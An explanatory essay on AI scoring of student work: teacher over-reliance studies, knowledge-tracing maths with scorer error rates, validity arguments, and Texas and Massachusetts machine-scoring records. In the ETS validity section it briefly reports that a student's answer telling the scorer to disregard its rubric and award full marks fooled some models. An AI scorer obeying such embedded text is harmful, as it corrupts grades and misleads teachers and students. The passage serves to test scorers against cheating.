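In interviews about FeedbackWriter, the essay-feedback system from Michigan, teaching assistants told Lu and colleagues that the model tended to be too strict and that they preferred this. They could find the passage and reverse the judgment if the model wrongly reported that a student had left something out, but nothing prompted them to look if it wrongly reported that the student had covered everything. In that case, one said, "I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues conclude that a designer who has to choose should make the model stricter.

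The argument makes sense, but it relies on what assistants remembered, which can't include errors they never noticed. It also assumes that reviewers will overrule a harsh model.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers notice errors in suggested marks, using 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told teachers at random that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them to give their own mark.

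| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers who left the suggested grade unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers left a bigger error if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points (14%), and it rose to 0.3 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and counties. When the suggestion was too lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

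Teachers were more willing to let a harsh mark stand when it came from an AI, which is a problem for the advice to make models stricter. But lenient suggestions still left larger errors than harsh ones under both labels, which fits what the assistants in Michigan described. The comparison between harsh and lenient marks is less reliable than the comparison between labels, because many teachers may be reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestions caused.

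It is unclear why the labels made a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but they also report that teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers answered the questions about ability after they had given their marks, so their answers are weak evidence about what caused the marks.

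Because the list showed which answers were correct, a teacher only had to count them to find the fair mark. In ordinary grading she would also have to find the errors, so she might miss more. But this was one exercise in an online survey, with nothing at stake for a real student. The AI label had an effect mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." The team is developing training that shows teachers when their judgment is likely to fail.

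### What a review screen should show

To reduce over-reliance, a review screen should show the student's work before the model's verdict. In the tank example, the teacher would see the graph and the student's 6, decide whether it is correct, and only then learn that the model marked it wrong. If she and the model disagree, she looks again. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a field experiment in which teaching assistants similarly received draft AI feedback only after they had finished grading. The assistants in Michigan said they also made up their own minds before checking the model's judgment, but their screen didn't require it.

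This order uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. A compromise is to use this order only for a random sample and for the items most likely to be wrong. The random sample should include work the model marked correct, since students rarely report undeserved credit.

People who trust the model too little need evidence of its accuracy. Lu and colleagues suggest showing how often people have agreed with the model on each rubric item, since they rarely overruled it on some items and often did on others. These agreement rates would help a teacher decide where to spend her time, but they are a doubtful measure of accuracy if people agreed because they saw the model's verdict first. It would be better to calculate the rates from work that people graded without seeing the verdict.

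It is less clear whether written reasons help teachers notice errors. A reason such as "the curve crosses the third gridline, and each gridline is one liter" gives the teacher something to check, whereas a fluent paragraph about the student's misunderstanding may only persuade her. The praise experiment tested general reasoning, so it can't show whether specific readings work better. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, compares grading with no AI, with a suggested grade, and with a suggested grade plus a short explanation. The Greek experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion.

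The supervisors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. A high approval rate like this doesn't show that review is working, because we would expect it from inattentive supervisors as well as from good drafts. A school could tell the two apart by using the statistics study's method of planting errors. It would add them to the review queue and remove any that supervisors miss before students see them. If a teacher misses 8 of 20 planted errors, she is probably missing between 20% and 60% of similar errors. Half of the planted errors should give students too much credit, because reviewers say those are the hardest to spot.

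## What changes when the model's output counts as a score

A student can check a wrong hint against her graph and ignore it, but she can't check a wrong score that the system never shows her. In the tank example, the student who correctly typed 6 gets an easier graph next and has no reason to suspect that a misread gridline caused this. A teacher who later opens her record sees a low estimate and a run of easy problems, as he would for a student who was struggling.

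How much harm one false score does depends on how the learner model uses it.

### One answer, two estimates

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson described in 1994, is a classic way to run a learner model. Its estimate for each skill is the probability that the student knows it. The method needs four numbers, given here with made-up values:

- the prior, which is the probability that she knew the skill before this answer (0.5)
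- the slip rate, which is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway (0.1)
- the guess rate, which is the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly anyway (0.2)
- the learning rate, which is the chance that a student who didn't know it learns it from this problem (0.1)

After a correct answer, the probability that she already knew the skill is

prior × (1 − slip) ÷ [prior × (1 − slip) + (1 − prior) × guess]

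= 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

The system then allows for learning. One tenth of the remaining 0.18 moves across, and the new estimate is 0.84.

If the model misreads the graph and records the same 6 as wrong, the system uses the chances of a wrong answer instead:

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 0.11

With learning added, the estimate is 0.20. The student did nothing differently, but her estimate is 0.64 lower than it should be.

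Suppose the system stops setting practice on a skill once a student's estimated mastery reaches 0.95, a common threshold. With accurate scoring, two correct answers take her to 0.96 and she moves on. If the first is misread as wrong, the next three correct answers raise her estimate from 0.20 to 0.58, 0.87 and then 0.97, so she needs four problems instead of two. The extra problems are annoying, but her later answers correct the estimate.

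A false "correct" is harder to repair. If the model twice accepts a wrong answer from her classmate, his estimate also reaches 0.96 and the system stops asking him about scales, so no new answers on that skill can lower the estimate. This error is also more worrying because students rarely contest credit they didn't earn.

### Allowing for the scorer's mistakes

For low-agreement items, Croteau and Heffernan advise against using the model's output as scored evidence at all. A middle option is to use the output but include the scorer's error rate in the update.

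Suppose the scorer marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A student who knows the skill is then marked correct if she answers correctly and the scorer is right, or if she slips and the scorer is wrong. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a student who doesn't know the skill, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Using 0.82 and 0.26 in the same calculation as before gives the middle row of the table.

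| How the system treats the score | Estimate if recorded right | Estimate if recorded wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Allows for 10% error | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Discards it, but still assumes some learning | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The score still carries considerable weight, but a wrong one now does less damage. Allowing for the model's errors in this way is mathematically the same as raising the slip rate from 0.10 to 0.18 and the guess rate from 0.20 to 0.26. A developer who estimates those two rates from answers the model has scored has therefore already allowed for some of its errors, perhaps without meaning to, and shouldn't allow for them twice.

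With the correction, two wrongly accepted answers are no longer enough to end practice. However, a student who gets everything right now needs three recorded successes to pass 0.95, because two take her only to 0.93. The correction also doesn't reduce the extra practice caused by a false "wrong", since a student whose first answer is misread needs five problems, still two more than her classmates.

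All this assumes that the scorer's errors are independent from one problem to the next and that somebody knows how often they happen. But a model that reads each gridline as one liter may do so on every graph in the lesson. A second correct answer, also misread, then lowers the estimate from 0.28 to 0.18, although it only repeats the same scoring error and adds no evidence about the student. A cautious designer could count several scores from similar figures as one until a person has checked the model's reading.

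### Students whose work the model misjudges more often

The scorer's error rate also has to be accurate for the individual student. Lucy and colleagues found that models describe student work less accurately when it contains a mistake, so a single average rate will fit the strongest students better than the weakest.

The direction of the error also varies. When Lucy and colleagues asked models whether students' work was correct, some models reported errors that weren't there, while others missed real ones. Models from the same developer didn't share a pattern, and neither did successive versions in the same family. A school that has measured its scorer's error rate may therefore find that the rate is wrong after a model update. The study asked about images of students' work and didn't test scoring in a tutor, so the size of the gap may not carry over. But there is no obvious reason for the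 problem to disappear when the model's answer becomes a score.

If the system assumes 10% error in both directions but the model actually accepts 30% of wrong answers, the system's estimate after one recorded success is 0.78 when it should be 0.70. This overestimate mostly affects students who still have something to learn. Using separate error rates for right and wrong answers would fix the problem in this example, but estimating them requires a checked sample with plenty of wrong answers, which a random sample from a strong class won't have.

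Correct answers can also hide mistakes. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 explanations that students wrote for 15 questions on Eedi, a British platform. One question was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 to get 3, then make the answer negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives −3, which is correct. The same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer there is 3.

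Human raters found such faulty reasoning behind a correct answer in 343 cases, or 1.6% of the total. Imran and Bulathwela tested models on 61 of them. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84%, compared with 57% for a small model trained on this dataset. Gemini also rejected 6% of the sound explanations. Two open models detected about as many of the faulty explanations as Gemini, but rejected between 32% and 45% of the sound ones. With only 61 cases, Gemini's true detection rate could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

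Because faulty reasoning behind a right answer is rare, even a 6% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about four false alarms for each real detection. Counting only students who answered correctly, I would put it at between two and three, based on their figures. Either way, a tutor that lowered the estimate at every alarm would do so for more students with sound reasoning than with faulty reasoning. It could instead ask a follow-up question, such as (−5) − (−8), and adjust the estimate based on the answer.

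An ordinary answer key also marks −3 as correct, so this isn't purely a fault of language models. Knowledge tracing can treat a lucky method as a kind of guess, but the guess rate differs widely from question to question. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases, and in both of them a common wrong method happened to give the right number. A question writer can try the known wrong methods on such a question and change the numbers if one gives the right answer, which takes much less effort than detecting the problem in students' explanations afterward.

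### What a validity argument has to show

Examination bodies have long had to justify relying on a score. They do this with a validity argument, a documented case that the scores mean what people take them to mean and can support the decisions based on them. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, the company behind the GRE and TOEFL, adapt this approach to scoring by language models in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024).

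They draw on the American testing profession's standards, which call for several kinds of evidence. Applied to the tank problem, these would be roughly as follows:

- Test content: the problem and its scoring rule concern reading a scale, and a spelling mistake costs nothing.
- Response processes: the scorer reaches its verdict from the student's reading of the graph, and not from her handwriting or the length of her answer.
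- Internal structure: scores on this problem fit with scores on similar ones, and the scorer agrees with trained people.
- Relations to other measures: students who score well here also do well on a separate test of the skill.
- Consequences: moving students on the basis of this score helps them, and somebody has looked for harm.
- Fairness: all of this holds for different groups of students.

The case was easier to make for older scoring engines. Specialists chose features such as grammar and organization, then trained a statistical model to predict human scores from them. If the human scores were sound, they provided evidence for the machine's scores. A language model given only a rubric and an essay lacks that link to human scores. Casabianca and colleagues therefore also ask for reasons for choosing the model, a record of the prompt, expert review of the model's stated reasons for its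 scores, and repeated scoring of a fixed set of answers to see whether the scores drift. Repeated scoring matters because the provider can change or withdraw the model. They also found that GPT-4's scores varied even at the setting meant to make it most consistent.

They want tests for cheating too. A student can write in her answer that the scorer should disregard its rubric and award full marks. Casabianca and colleagues tried this on several models, and it worked on some.

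To show what such a file looks like, they had GPT-4 score writing from three tests. The table uses weighted kappas to compare how closely GPT-4 and e-rater, ETS's older engine, agreed with human ratings.

| Test | GPT-4 and people | e-rater and people |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis (for teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically scored weak essays a point too high and the best ones a point too low. Experts judged the reasons it gave accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using GPT-4's scores alone in these tests.

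The GPT-4 version used there dates from 2023, and current models grade far better. The gaps in the file are less dated, because a better model would not fill them by itself. Nobody had scored the same answers at different times, the sample was too small to compare groups of test takers, and nobody had looked at how the scores related to the rest of the exam.

On 123 TOEFL answers, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.79 with a second human rater's, higher than the 0.70 between the two human raters. Casabianca and colleagues still want a person to evaluate the scores, because a high correlation doesn't establish that GPT-4 agreed for the right reasons. They also warn that gathering all this evidence is expensive, so a ready-made model may save less money than it seems to.

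### How much evidence for which use

A tutor that picks the next practice problem doesn't need the same supporting evidence as a university entrance test. The table shows one way to match the evidence to the stakes.

| Use | What a false score does | Evidence to have first | How people can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Sets problems that are too easy or too hard, or ends practice early | Error rates on right and wrong answers, from a sample people have checked | Later answers, a button to contest the score, occasional review problems |
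| Course grade | Changes a result that the student sees but has to argue about | The same, plus agreement with teachers on each criterion, for weak and strong students separately | The teacher reviews doubtful cases and decides every complaint |
| Public examination | Can affect a student's future, in the hands of people who have never met her | The full validity argument, including drift, fairness and attempts to cheat | A human score replaces the machine's, with time to appeal |

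The first row is harmless only to the extent that the record stays private. If the tutor's estimate appears on a teacher's dashboard and she uses it to group students, the practice score becomes closer to a grade, even though nobody decided that it should. The developer therefore has to consider who will see the score and how they will use it, as well as how it is produced.

A school can check the tutor's estimates by giving a short test, scored by people or by a reliable key, to students whom the tutor has just moved on. If the tutor gives each student in a group a 95% chance of knowing a skill, about 95% of the group should know it. With the slip and guess rates above, about 86 or 87 in 100 would answer one question correctly. If only 65 do, the estimates are wrong, even if the model agreed closely with teachers in the pilot.

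### Texas: a quarter to people, and rising complaints

Texas has run machine scoring on a far larger scale than any tutoring study. Its STAAR state tests include written answers and essays, which an engine scores by using measures of writing quality and meaning to predict the score a trained person would give. The engine is not a chatbot. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer in English first, and at least 25% then go to people. If a person scores an answer, the person's score is the one that counts. Only people score the Spanish tests.

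According to The Texas Tribune (2024), Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year with automated scoring.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports on 9.69 million answers to the reading and writing tests. People supplied the final score for 28.2% of them. Some went to people at random, as a check, and others because the engine had low confidence or the answer was unusual. The people scoring them didn't see the engine's score, which avoids the influence that a visible verdict had on the tutors in *AI Knows Best?*

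In the random sample, the engine matched the final human score on 87.1% of short answers, while two human scorers matched each other on 84.8%. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because it was trained on part of that sample and because experts had settled some of the human disagreements. Among low-confidence answers, the engine's rate fell to 72.5% and the human rate to 78.9%. So the confidence signal found answers that the engine scored poorly and people scored somewhat better.

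Essays were harder for the engine to score. On the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, it differed from the human score by two or more points in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the grade. Average scores were still very close, including for boys, girls, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and those still learning English. A school's average can therefore be about right while quite a few of its students have the wrong score. Because the comparison grouped students by demographics and not by writing ability, it can't show whether the engine mis-scores weak writers more often than strong ones.

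Fixed rules gave a zero to about 10% of the essays, and nearly 16% in third grade, without a person scoring them. Most of these essays had fewer than nine words or consisted mainly of text copied from the test. The rules are sensible enough, and most of the zeros are surely deserved. But the agency removed these essays before calculating the engine's agreement with people, so a developer who quotes only that figure leaves them out.

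Texas districts can ask for a human to rescore an answer, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. They made 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Tribune. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

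This doesn't measure how bad the engine is. Requests roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026 while raised scores doubled, so the share of requests that succeeded fell from around 31% to 21%, as we'd expect if districts had started to send in less promising cases. Of the raised scores, 58% had come from the computer and 42% from people. If the engine still scores nearly three-quarters of answers alone, human scores were overrepresented among those that changed. But people get the difficult answers, so this doesn't show that they score worse. Districts have little reason to pay for a second look at a score that seems too high, so we can learn almost nothing about false credit from these figures.

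News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that scores rose on about a third of the tests rescored in Dallas. Texas judge Scott Brister was not persuaded by the district's argument from this result, and noted in his opinion that rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is correct for a single essay, but less convincing when several trained readers, working independently, would all have given the higher score. To settle the matter, a state could have three people rescore a random sample.

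### Massachusetts: a fault that averages would miss

The Massachusetts case is smaller but more useful for designing checks. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the state's tests in 2025. A teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some scores didn't fit her students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent reread three of them and found that two were off by a point or two. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

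A human scorer was already checking 10% of essays. If that sample was random, it would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000 essays, and people and the machine sometimes disagree even when there is no fault. Even if every faulty score was six points too low, the statewide average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points, too little to notice by monitoring averages. Sending each large disagreement to a second person would have been much more likely to catch the fault, since a 0 that should be a 6 is hard to explain as strict scoring.

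The delay before scores become final did work. The state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. The teacher had also read the essays and, unlike any scorer hired by the state, knew her students. The contractor then rescored the affected essays, and the state says it resolved the fault by early August.

The scorer was right about nearly everybody and very wrong about a few, unlike one that errs at random 10% of the time. If a learner model had used an average error rate of 0.2%, the system would have treated that 0 as almost certainly correct.

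Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, updated in September 2025, keeps the 10% check for grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, the machine and a person each score every essay. This costs far more, but the state can catch a large error on any essay instead of only one in ten.

### The rules in Europe and England

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education, including when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. This definition extends beyond examinations and seems to include an AI tutor that scores an answer and uses the score to choose the next problem. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people, and a running estimate of each student's skills looks a lot like a profile.

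Under the Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, declare accuracy and design for human oversight. The Act also mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. The original text applied the suppliers' duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Schools and suppliers should check the amended text for the date in force.

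England treats classroom products and qualifications separately. The Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI mainly cover areas such as harmful content, monitoring, privacy, security and testing. A product can do well in all these areas and still have a poor learner model, so a school that wants to use its scores also needs the checks described above.

The 2024 AI policy from Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, is stricter about marking. It bars exam boards from using AI as the sole marker of a student's work because Ofqual's rules require human judgment. The policy leaves room for AI in a supporting role, such as checking the quality of human marking. Schaus and Ronval suggest a similar use for the Belgian entrance exam.
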